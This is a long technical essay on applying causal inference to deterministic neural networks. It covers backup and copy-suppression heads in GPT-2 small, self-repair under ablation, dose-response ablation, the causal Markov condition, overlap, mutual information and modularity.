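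*When Dependence Disappears* argues that near-independence can arise even without tuning. In its toy example, predators suppress prey growth in one phase of an ecological cycle and increase it in the other. If the system spends equal time in both phases, the pooled data show almost no dependence. The equal split is itself a kind of balance, but a roughly equal split is enough to make the dependence hard to detect in a finite sample.

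Effects can also cancel in a network with nonlinear components. A head that raises the correct logit on half the prompts and lowers it by a similar amount on the other half has an average effect near zero. Researchers can detect this by looking at the effect on each prompt before averaging, but they can't observe individual effects in slugs or patients.

In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) argues that homeostasis differs from cancelling paths, using the example of the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed steady. He expects homeostasis to cause widespread violations of faithfulness and holds that the traditional defences of that assumption do not cover them. However, the governor works by feedback, which a single forward pass lacks because each layer can respond only to earlier ones.

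### Whether gradient descent is a form of tuning

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the training loss, so trained weights are not a random draw. Training can push them towards a set of measure zero, such as the weights for which two pathways cancel exactly. In the linear model above, the total effect of X on Y is a + bc. Suppose the loss is ½(a + bc)², which penalises any influence of X on Y. If only a changes, each step of size η replaces a with a − η(a + bc), which multiplies the total effect by (1 − η). With η = 0.1 and an initial total effect of 2, the effect after 100 steps is about 0.00005, and almost any other starting point also leads to near-perfect cancellation.

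Training should favour cancelling pathways only where cancellation lowers the loss. If two pathways cancel and have no other use, the model would do equally well without either, so the loss gives no gradient towards that arrangement. Cancellation should be favoured when an early component is useful overall but has a side effect that raises the loss. Even then, cancelling only part of the side effect will often give the lowest loss.

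*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes an attention head that fits this account, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. This counteracts naive copying and improves the model's calibration, which helps explain why training would preserve the head's behaviour. The mechanism accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's impact.

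Exact duplication is harder to explain, because a second copy of a component that already works does not lower the loss. But two components with different functions may do the same thing on the narrow sets of prompts that circuit studies use.

### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found such stand-ins in GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

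The circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and four others use this signal to steer attention away from "John". Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers, 10.7 (the copy-suppression head) and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the head's direct route to the logits, and kept the other heads at their original values. To check for copies they had missed, they then ablated all three name movers at once, and the score fell by only 5 per cent. A second round of path patching, with the name movers still ablated, revealed heads that now wrote the correct name to the output. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers".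 Four already resembled name movers in the intact model. The effect of head 10.7 changed from negative to positive after the ablation.

The group knockout was necessary because the backups do little while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks 141 of the model's heads by importance and measures the probability that a randomly chosen one of the eight backups ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model gave a probability of 0.60, a little better than chance. The probability rose to 0.94 when the ranking used how much each head's effect grew after the name movers were removed. A head's contribution thus depends on the state of other heads, and patching results for the IOI heads include that interaction.

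Circuit faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit's score matches the whole model's, does not detect missing backups. The full 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the model's score, while a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same set of heads from the circuit and the whole model, then compares their scores. They motivate it with an example of two identical circuits joined by OR, much like the two-copy network. When they removed whole classes of heads, the model did much better than the simpler circuit, showing that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

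A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to compare them all. The published 26-head circuit looked complete when tested on random subsets and whole classes of heads, but a greedy search showed that it is also incomplete. The search added heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and it found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score.

### Self-repair beyond one circuit

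Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backups. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favours networks that don't depend on any one part. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

In one experiment, researchers ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts and measured two effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit after later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation deprives later layers of information.

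After one attention layer was ablated, another sometimes contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the response explained 92 per cent of the variance in the downstream changes, and almost all of it came from the MLPs.

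This kind of robustness seems to waste parameters, since nobody ablates layers in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would favor backups as dropout does.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads rather than whole layers, and general text rather than factual prompts, including a million tokens from Pythia-1B's training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating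 a useful head improved the prediction.

Part of the compensation comes from layer normalisation. Ablating a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by a factor of 1.02. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

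Rushing and Nanda also identified what they call anti-erasure. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons produced much of this effect on any given token, but which neurons did so varied across prompts. They concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

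### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a single explanation, that components which seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated signal. An ordinary ablation cannot show this because it compares only the intact and ablated states, where a component that switches on in response to damage can look the same as one that responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad et al. therefore varied the signal in steps.

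In the study, four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single attribute, and the analysis used only the pairs that a model judged correctly. The score was the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 52.7 to 56.6 per cent of the total effect on the verdict.

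For one prompt, let a be a core neuron's activation and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. Let m be their midpoint and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to the value v then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

The natural activation is a dose of +1, the partner's activation is −1, and the midpoint, which carries no information about the verdict, is 0. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation on the true statement then gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2. The experimenter meant to remove the signal but instead pushed it past its value on the false one.

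Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but not on every prompt. On the IOI task, mean-ablating name mover 9.6 gave a median dose of +0.03, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40 per cent of prompt pairs. For name mover 9.9, it fell outside that range for 8 per cent.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later "direction" contributed to the verdict. A direction here is a unit with a fixed output vector, such as a neuron. They replaced its activation with its value on the partner prompt, where they had dosed the core by the mirror-image amount, and recorded how much the score fell. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution E followed an approximately straight line:

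E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how the direction responds to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. The intercept, "own", can differ between true and false statements. One Gemma neuron had a slope of −0.727 and an intercept of −0.332 for true statements. Its fitted contribution is therefore −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core is neutral and +0.40 when the core's signal is inverted. A conventional ablation study would record this neuron as compensating for the loss of the core's signal, although its contribution already opposed the verdict in the intact model.

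Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at +½ and −½, depending on the model. The size of the slope correlated with how closely the core's output vector matched the weights through which the later direction reads the residual stream (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Since those weights are fixed before any ablation, this supports the idea that the connection was already in place. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses checked.

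On this account, no component has to detect damage or change its function. Ablation changes a counterweight's output only by changing its input. In the toy models of McGrath and colleagues, a unit x copies an outside value u, and the output is x + f. Permanent erasure sets f = −x, whereas true self-repair sets f = 0 as long as x = u and f = u otherwise. The dose results favour something like partial erasure, in which f changes gradually with x instead of switching from 0 to u.

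Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights: negative head 10.7, name mover 10.0 and five backups. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, seven times the size of the next largest. Two other backups barely responded. Negative head 11.10 had a curved response, which became a straight line when the researchers also held head 10.7 at its partner value. Much of the core's effect on 11.10 had passed through 10.7.

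A counterweight can oppose the core without lowering the correct answer. A head with an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of −0.1 supports the right name throughout, contributing 0.2 in the intact model, where the core is active, and 0.3 when the core is neutral. Wang and colleagues' backups seem to be closer to this case, since heads with slightly positive effects became the main contributors after the knockout.

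The evidence for a straight line is also weaker than the word "law" suggests. The held-out doses lay between the fitted ones, and a quadratic curve predicted them better, although the curvature was small. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The main experiment covered one task and one answer position. Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 directions by choosing units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence of how common counterweights are in general. When the intact model was dropped from the fit in the IOI test, two of the later heads failed and one head that the core cannot influence passed.

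*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that one mechanism explains every case. In Pythia-410M, removing ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) one at a time released the copy-suppression heads almost completely, as the counterweight account predicts. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected later heads still produced a response in the suppression heads, but not in the backup heads. Backup in this model must therefore depend on an indirect route, so it may not be a simple release of direct opposition.

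### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Philosophers encountered the same problems in the counterfactual theory of causation, under which an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two of the philosophers' standard cases to neural networks.

In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the simple test implies that neither throw was a cause. The two-copy network has this structure. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

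Mueller says that ordinary ablation finds the active cause in a case of preemption and misses the backup, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's would still break the bottle, and ablating a head with a perfect backup would likewise show no total effect. Path patching avoids this problem because it holds the other heads fixed, so the backups can't compensate.

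Once researchers have found the active cause, they can ablate it and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. This doesn't work under overdetermination, because ablating any one cause leaves the output unchanged. Researchers can instead ablate sets of components, or use both noising and denoising. In the two-copy network, noising H1 on a heads run leaves the output at 1, but denoising H1 on a tails run changes it from 0 to 1. If the output were H1 AND H2, noising H1 on a heads run would change the output, but denoising it on a tails run would not.

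Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. A component's effect can still fall below a study's threshold if the others have already pushed a downstream unit close to its maximum.

The first event in a chain of causes can have no overall effect on the last, because its effects along different pathways cancel. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder, which created both the danger and the escape from it. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can therefore discard real steps in a computation.

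Mueller gives a case from Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit it reported fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained layer-0 features for particular numbers, layer-1 features for sequences of numbers and layer-2 features for increasing sequences.

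## What is lost without independent noise

The independent disturbances in a standard causal model justify the causal Markov condition, help researchers tell cause from effect, produce the rare combinations of values that overlap requires, and keep measures of information finite. A trained network has no such disturbances inside it, so researchers must do without these benefits or obtain them by intervening.

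Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives a rule for causation that assumes every quantity has some source of variation independent of its other causes. Under this assumption, A causes B exactly when A is correlated with B, everything correlated with A is also correlated with B, and something correlated with B is not correlated with A. For example, storms cause cancelled flights, and the last condition is met because strikes are correlated with cancelled flights but not with storms. In the two-copy network, the rule fails to identify H1 as a cause of Y because everything that varies with Y also varies with H1. Papineau rejects the rule as a definition of causation, but his own theory also relies on independent outside inputs.

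### Dependent words and the causal Markov condition

The usual way to guarantee the causal Markov condition is to assume that the disturbances are independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, this guarantee no longer holds if two variables share a cause that the model leaves out, because their disturbances are then dependent.

The Markov condition holds if the whole prompt is treated as a single variable, since each activation is constant given its parents. But researchers often want to know the effect of one word, and then each token has to be a separate root of the graph. Roots have no parents, so the Markov condition requires them to be independent of each other. Words in natural text are not independent. For example, "Francisco" seldom appears without "San" before it.

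Suppose two binary tokens, T1 and T2, agree in 90 per cent of texts, and two hidden units copy them (H1 := T1 and H2 := T2). No path in the graph joins H1 to H2, so d-separation implies that they are independent, but they also agree in 90 per cent of texts. The Markov condition fails only at the roots, because H1 is still constant given T1. Activations that depend on different tokens nevertheless inherit the dependence between those tokens.

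Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, handle this by letting outside variables act as common causes of several inputs. They assume that the inputs do not cause each other, and defend this for images because someone can paint over one patch without changing the neighbouring pixels. They note that the assumption fails in sequence prediction, where each output becomes the next input. It also fails when a language model writes text. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead joins the network to a causal model of its input features, so one feature can influence another.

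Researchers can also make the tokens independent by design. In a template such as "When Mary and John went to the [place], John gave a [object] to", they can draw the place and the object separately at random. The graph with those two words as separate roots then satisfies the Markov condition.

Even so, the input remains a common cause of the activations. In the two-copy network, the fork H1 ← X → H2 makes the hidden units perfectly correlated although neither affects the other. After the first attention layer of a transformer, an activation can depend on its own token and every earlier one, so any two activations share at least part of their input. A correlation between them is therefore weak evidence that one affects the other. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an activation that accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The activation may cause the refusal, or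 earlier layers may encode another concept that causes both.

Conditioning on a summary of the input does not remove this confounding. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and H1 and H2 both copy it. If we condition only on whether X is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), H1 and H2 are still perfectly correlated within each group. Labels such as "harmful" or "about France" are summaries of this kind, because many different prompts share them.

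### Telling cause from effect

When two variables are correlated, independence tests cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X, but noise can make the direction identifiable. An additive-noise model has the form Y = f(X) + E, where the noise E is independent of X. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) describes fitting such a model by regressing the effect on the cause while requiring the residual, the part of the effect that the regression fails to predict, to be independent of the cause. If this works in only one direction, that is the causal direction.

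For example, let X and E be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + E. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual E, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of ½ and a residual of (X − E)/2. This residual is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. When Y = 2, both X and E must be 1, so the residual is 0, but when Y = 0 the residual can be anything from −1 to 1. Only the first regression leaves an independent residual, so the method gives the correct answer, that X is the cause.

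If X and E were both Gaussian, the backward residual would also be independent, and the method could not identify the causal direction. LiNGAM (the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which extends this idea to many variables, therefore allows at most one Gaussian disturbance. With nonlinear functions, the direction can usually be identified even if the noise is Gaussian.

In a deterministic network, Y = f(X) exactly, so the forward residual is always zero and therefore independent of X. If f is invertible, the backward residual is also zero, and both directions pass the independence test. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) therefore treats such relations as outside the scope of additive-noise methods.

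If f is not invertible, only one of the two variables determines the other, but inside a network this asymmetry does not always show the causal direction. It does for a ReLU unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The input determines the output, but an output of 0 does not determine the input. If H1 := X and H2 := |X|, however, H2 is a function of H1 even though neither unit feeds the other. Methods for finding the direction between two variables usually assume that the two have no common cause, and here X is a common cause of both.

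Regressing one neuron on another usually leaves a residual, because most pairs of neurons are not exact functions of each other. This residual comes from other units that respond to the same input, so it is not independent noise. For example, if H1 := X, H2 := X² and Y := H1 + H2, a linear regression of Y on H1 leaves a residual that depends entirely on H1.

### Finding direction without noise

*Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) proposed a method for noiseless, invertible relations called information-geometric causal inference (IGCI). It assumes that if X causes Y, the distribution of X and the function f that maps X to Y are independent, because they come from separate mechanisms of nature.

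To make this precise, rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1, let f be increasing, and let p(x) be the probability density of X. The postulate then becomes

∫ log f′(x) p(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In words, X is neither more nor less common where f is steep. The right-hand side is never positive, because the average slope is 1 and the logarithm is concave. The method therefore computes the left-hand side, C, and concludes that X causes Y if C is negative and that Y causes X if C is positive.

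For instance, if X is uniform on [0, 1] and f(x) = x², then C = ln 2 − 1, or about −0.31, which correctly indicates that X causes Y. The values of Y pile up near 0, where f is flat. If Y caused X instead, it would be a coincidence that Y is most common where the inverse function, √y, is steepest.

This postulate is hard to defend for a trained network, because training fits the function to the distribution of its inputs. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) associates self-supervised pre-training, the method by which language models learn from raw text, with the assumption that the distribution of inputs is informative about the relation between input and output. IGCI assumes the opposite. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) treats independent noise as a special case of a wider principle, that causal mechanisms neither influence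 nor inform each other. A trained network lacks the noise and also violates the wider principle, because gradient descent adjusts all the layers together.

A small change to the example makes the method fail. Suppose X has density 2x instead of being uniform, and a unit has learned f(x) = x², which spreads its outputs evenly between 0 and 1. Then C = ln 2 − ½, or about 0.19, which wrongly indicates that Y causes X. The same error occurs whenever f is the cumulative distribution function of a non-uniform input. A unit could plausibly learn a function close to this, because such a function maps common inputs to outputs that are far apart.

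Training can also violate the postulate in a way that helps the method. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks learn to map inputs of the same class close together. Such a function tends to be flat where inputs are common and steep in the gaps between classes. This makes C more negative, so the method gives the right direction even though its assumption doesn't hold.

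A researcher could make the postulate true for the first layer by feeding the trained network inputs chosen without regard to its weights. This would not help in deeper layers. The inputs to layer 5, for example, come from layers 1 to 4, and training fitted all five layers together.

In *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (2014), Janzing, Steudel and colleagues interpret a large positive C differently. They show that a smooth, invertible function f from a cube to itself can expand volume by a factor of e^c or more on at most a share e^(−c) of the cube, which is less than 1 per cent for c = 5. They doubt that observed inputs falling in such a small region were independent of f. In a network, a large positive C would therefore be better evidence that training had adapted a layer to its inputs than that the layer's output caused its input.

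IGCI is also limited in practice to relations with little noise and strong nonlinearity, according to *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014). In the two-copy network, copying is the identity function, so C is zero in both directions and doesn't indicate the causal direction. This matters little in practice, because the architecture already fixes the direction of every arrow.

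### Combinations that never occur

To estimate the effect of an activation M on the output Y from natural runs, a researcher has to adjust for the input X, which influences both. The standard adjustment formula is

P(y | do(m)) = Σₓ P(y | m, x) P(x).

For each input x, the researcher takes the runs in which M happened to equal m, finds how often Y equals y, and weights the result by how common x is. The formula is valid if X is not an effect of M and blocks every path between M and Y that has an arrow into M.

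Mediation analysis asks how much of an input's effect passes through M. Its central quantity is the expected output when the input is x but M behaves as it would under another input, x′. Given some assumptions about confounding, Pearl's mediation formula computes this from natural runs as

Σₘ E[Y | x, m] P(m | x′).

The adjustment formula and the mediation formula both condition Y on x and m. A conditional probability given x and m has P(m | x) P(x) in its denominator, so it is undefined if P(m | x) = 0. The adjustment formula therefore needs P(m | x) > 0 for every input x that occurs, and the mediation formula needs it for every value m that occurs under x′.

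In the two-copy network, P(H1 = 0 | X = 1) = 0, because H1 always copies the coin. The adjustment formula for the effect of do(H1 = 0) gives

P(Y = 1 | do(H1 = 0)) = ½ × P(Y = 1 | H1 = 0, X = 0) + ½ × P(Y = 1 | H1 = 0, X = 1).

The first conditional probability is 0 and the second is undefined, so natural runs show only that the answer lies between 0 and ½. More data would not narrow this range. If the output were Y := H1 instead of H1 OR H2, every natural run would look the same, but the answer would be 0 instead of ½. The effect is therefore not identified from observation. The mediation formula is also undefined when x is heads and x′ is tails, because it includes the expected output given H1 = 0 and X = 1.

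A little noise would supply the missing data. If H1 miscopied the coin 1 per cent of the time, 10,000 runs would include about 50 heads runs with H1 = 0. The output would be 1 in all of them because of H2, and the adjustment formula would give the correct answer of ½. Such random errors act as small natural experiments. An intervention supplies the same information directly. Applying do(H1 = 0) to one heads run and one tails run gives outputs of 1 and 0, which average to ½. However, the intervention puts the heads run in a state that no natural input produces, which can cause difficulties in larger networks.

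Overlap fails in the same way for every activation in a deterministic transformer. It holds for sampled text, unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, because the model gives every possible next token a non-zero probability after any prompt.

Adjusting for less than the whole prompt can restore overlap, but it usually brings back confounding. For example, an activation M takes many values among prompts labelled "harmful", but whatever makes M differ between two prompts may also affect the output without going through M. Observational data are enough to estimate M's effect if part of the input varies independently of the rest and affects the output only through M. For example, if X1 and X2 are independent coins, M := X1 and Y := M + X2, then comparing unmodified runs with M = 0 and M = 1 gives the correct effect without adjustment.

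Knowing the order of the layers does not solve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem by Pearl that recovers the graph from natural data when the order of the variables is known. The theorem assumes the Markov condition and no hidden common causes. It also requires every combination of values to have positive probability and every arrow to be necessary for the graph to fit the data, and the two-copy network meets neither of these two requirements.

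When researchers choose interventions at random, overlap depends on the experimental design, which must give every intervention that a claim covers some chance of selection. Asiaee ensures this even when the experimenter wants to concentrate on suspected failures. With probability 1 − α, the sampler draws from the distribution that the claim is about, and otherwise it draws from one that favors suspected failures. Reweighting the results recovers the intended average, and no result has a weight above 1/(1 − α).

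### Information between the input and a layer

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and a layer's activations T, with H standing for entropy, it is

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X).

In a deterministic network, a layer's activations T have no uncertainty once the input X is known, which limits the use of the mutual information I(X; T) as a measure of how much of the input each layer keeps. If X is discrete and no two inputs produce the same activations, I(X; T) equals H(X), whatever the weights are. If X is continuous, I(X; T) is typically infinite, because exact real-valued activations can encode the input to any number of decimal places. In the two-copy network, the mutual information between any two variables is 1 bit, whether or not an arrow joins them.

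This problem was central to a dispute about the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that hidden layers first gain information about the input during training and then lose it. They suggested that this second phase, compression, explains why networks perform well on new data. To get finite values for the information, they divided each neuron's range into bins and treated all activations within a bin as equal.

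Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code, but the compression phase disappeared when they replaced the tanh units with ReLU units. They traced the difference to the bins. Unlike the output of a ReLU unit, which keeps growing for large positive inputs, the output of a tanh unit levels off at −1 and 1. As the tanh unit's weight grows, nearly all its outputs end up in the two outermost bins, and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. They also described linear networks that compute the same function but have different measured information, so the measure cannot explain how well a network performs on new data.

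Goldfeld and colleagues similarly concluded that the apparent rise and fall was an estimation error caused by the bins. The dataset had 4,096 equally likely inputs, and as they made the bins smaller, the measured information approached ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats (12 bits), at every stage of training. But they argued that the rise and fall still reflected real changes in how tightly a layer clusters its inputs, which the binned measure tracks.

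They added independent Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use, to get a well-defined quantity. Small amounts did little harm on a handwritten-digit task. The deterministic network made an average of 50 errors, compared with 51 at a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that other researchers add noise only when they measure the information and leave the network unchanged.

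With noise, mutual information measures how well inputs can be distinguished using a noisy reading of the layer. Suppose two equally likely inputs give a neuron activations of 0 and 0.01. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, a reading almost always identifies the input, so the mutual information is close to 1 bit. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the mutual information is close to zero. This is a reasonable way to study how a layer arranges its inputs, but the result depends on the noise level, which the researcher has to justify if the noise is not part of the network.

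A recent theorem shows how uninformative the noiseless quantity can be for language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with smooth activation functions and randomly initialised weights almost surely gives every prompt a different final vector at the last token. For any two prompts, the weights that give them the same vector form a set of measure zero, and a finite number of gradient steps almost surely does not reach that set. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions.

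The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding could in principle make two vectors coincide. Nikolaou and colleagues found no such case in billions of comparisons across six models. The mutual information between the prompt and this vector therefore equals the entropy of the prompts, both before and after training. Conditioning on this vector also fixes the prompt, and hence every other activation in the network. Finding information about a feature of the prompt in a layer is therefore no evidence that the model uses that information, and testing this requires an intervention.

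## Whether an intervention leaves the rest of the network alone

An intervention on a component shows what that component does only if it leaves the functions that compute the other variables unchanged. This assumption is called modularity. It holds exactly for individual activations in a trained network, but is less certain for the variables that usually interest interpretability researchers, such as a group of heads or a concept.

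### The dispute over modularity

Modularity is central to the graphical approach to causation. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, proved that a definition of causal models based on modularity is equivalent to the standard one. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, used modularity as the premise of their argument for the causal Markov condition. On their account, an intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes and leaves the other causal relations unchanged. They argued that anyone who thinks people can use causes to manipulate effects must also accept the Markov condition.

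*Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) argues that this argument is invalid and that its conclusion is weaker than the Markov condition. Interpretability researchers don't need the argument, because a network's architecture guarantees modularity, and it also guarantees the Markov condition when the whole prompt is one variable.

In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) makes the more basic objection that many real causal systems are not modular. She considers a version of modularity in which each effect has a cause of its own that affects nothing else in the system. Her counterexample is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor, which closes a circuit, and a solenoid then pulls a catch that releases a lever. The lever pushes up the rack and also breaks the circuit. Since the rack is bolted to the lever, nothing inside a working toaster can move the rack alone. Cartwright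 argues that the bolt doesn't count as a separate cause of the rack's movement because it is part of the reason the toaster's causal laws hold.

She also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing all of them. If every causal system were modular, either such a device would be impossible or the steps inside it would not be causal, and neither seems plausible.

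Cartwright sets aside another version of modularity, in which a second system could exist with the same laws, except that one law is replaced by setting its variable to a chosen value. She sees no reason to assume that such systems always exist. They do exist for a neural network, because software can replace any of its functions with a constant. But the network lacks the kind of modularity she discusses, because without independent noise no activation has a cause of its own. For its customers, a commercial model resembles her sealed device, because they can change the prompt but not the activations, although the developer can change anything in the model.

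### Overwriting a single activation

The weights are frozen during a patching experiment, so overwriting an activation doesn't change the function that any other component computes, even if no natural input produces the new value.

An intervention can change other values in the network without violating modularity, as long as the functions that compute those values stay the same. Suppose a residual stream has two entries, (3, 4). Root-mean-square layer normalisation, ignoring the learned gains, divides both by 3.54, so the second entry becomes 1.13. If an experimenter overwrites the first entry with 0, the divisor falls to 2.83 and the second entry becomes 1.41. The normalised second entry changes because it depends on both entries, but the function that computes it is the same as before. Modularity seems to fail only if the causal graph omits the arrow from the first entry to the normalised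 second entry.

Self-repair is also compatible with modularity. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 stopped lowering the correct name's logit and began to raise it. The ablation had changed the head's input but not its weights, so self-repair is an ordinary downstream effect. It does make it unreliable to add up the effects of components measured one at a time, but that calculation assumes additivity, which modularity does not imply.

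Modularity can fail in practice in a few ways. If researchers remove a head and then resume training, every other function may change. Editing a weight, unlike overwriting an activation, changes many functions at once, because a transformer uses the same weights at every token position. A coding error can have a similar effect. To save time, software often stores the keys and values that attention heads have already computed. If a patched run reuses keys and values from an unpatched run, later positions will not respond to the patch. Patching an activation with its own value does not reveal this error, because the stored keys and values are then correct.

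### Variables defined from other variables

James Woodward requires the variables in a causal model to be independently fixable, meaning that each can be set to any of its possible values whatever the others are set to. The four variables of the two-copy network meet this requirement because an experimenter can set all 16 combinations of their values, even though overlap fails in natural runs.

Let S be a new variable equal to H1 + H2. We cannot set S to 1 while H1 and H2 are both 1, because their sum is then 2. There are also two ways to set S to 1. The table shows the result of each under the original output rule and under a variant in which the output copies H1.

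| H1 | H2 | S | Output if Y := H1 OR H2 | Output if Y := H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the OR rule, S = 1 always gives an output of 1, however the experimenter sets it. If Y := H1, the output depends on which unit the experimenter changes, so do(S = 1) has no single effect. Natural runs don't reveal this problem, because S is always 0 or 2 in them and predicts the output perfectly under either rule.

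The problem arises because S is a label for a combination of activations, not because it is a sum. If the network had a third unit that computed H1 + H2 and passed the result on, an experimenter could set that unit to 1 without changing H1 or H2. The unit would then no longer equal the sum, as with any intervention that breaks the link between a variable and its causes. The residual stream is a sum that the network computes and later layers take as input, so overwriting it is an ordinary intervention.

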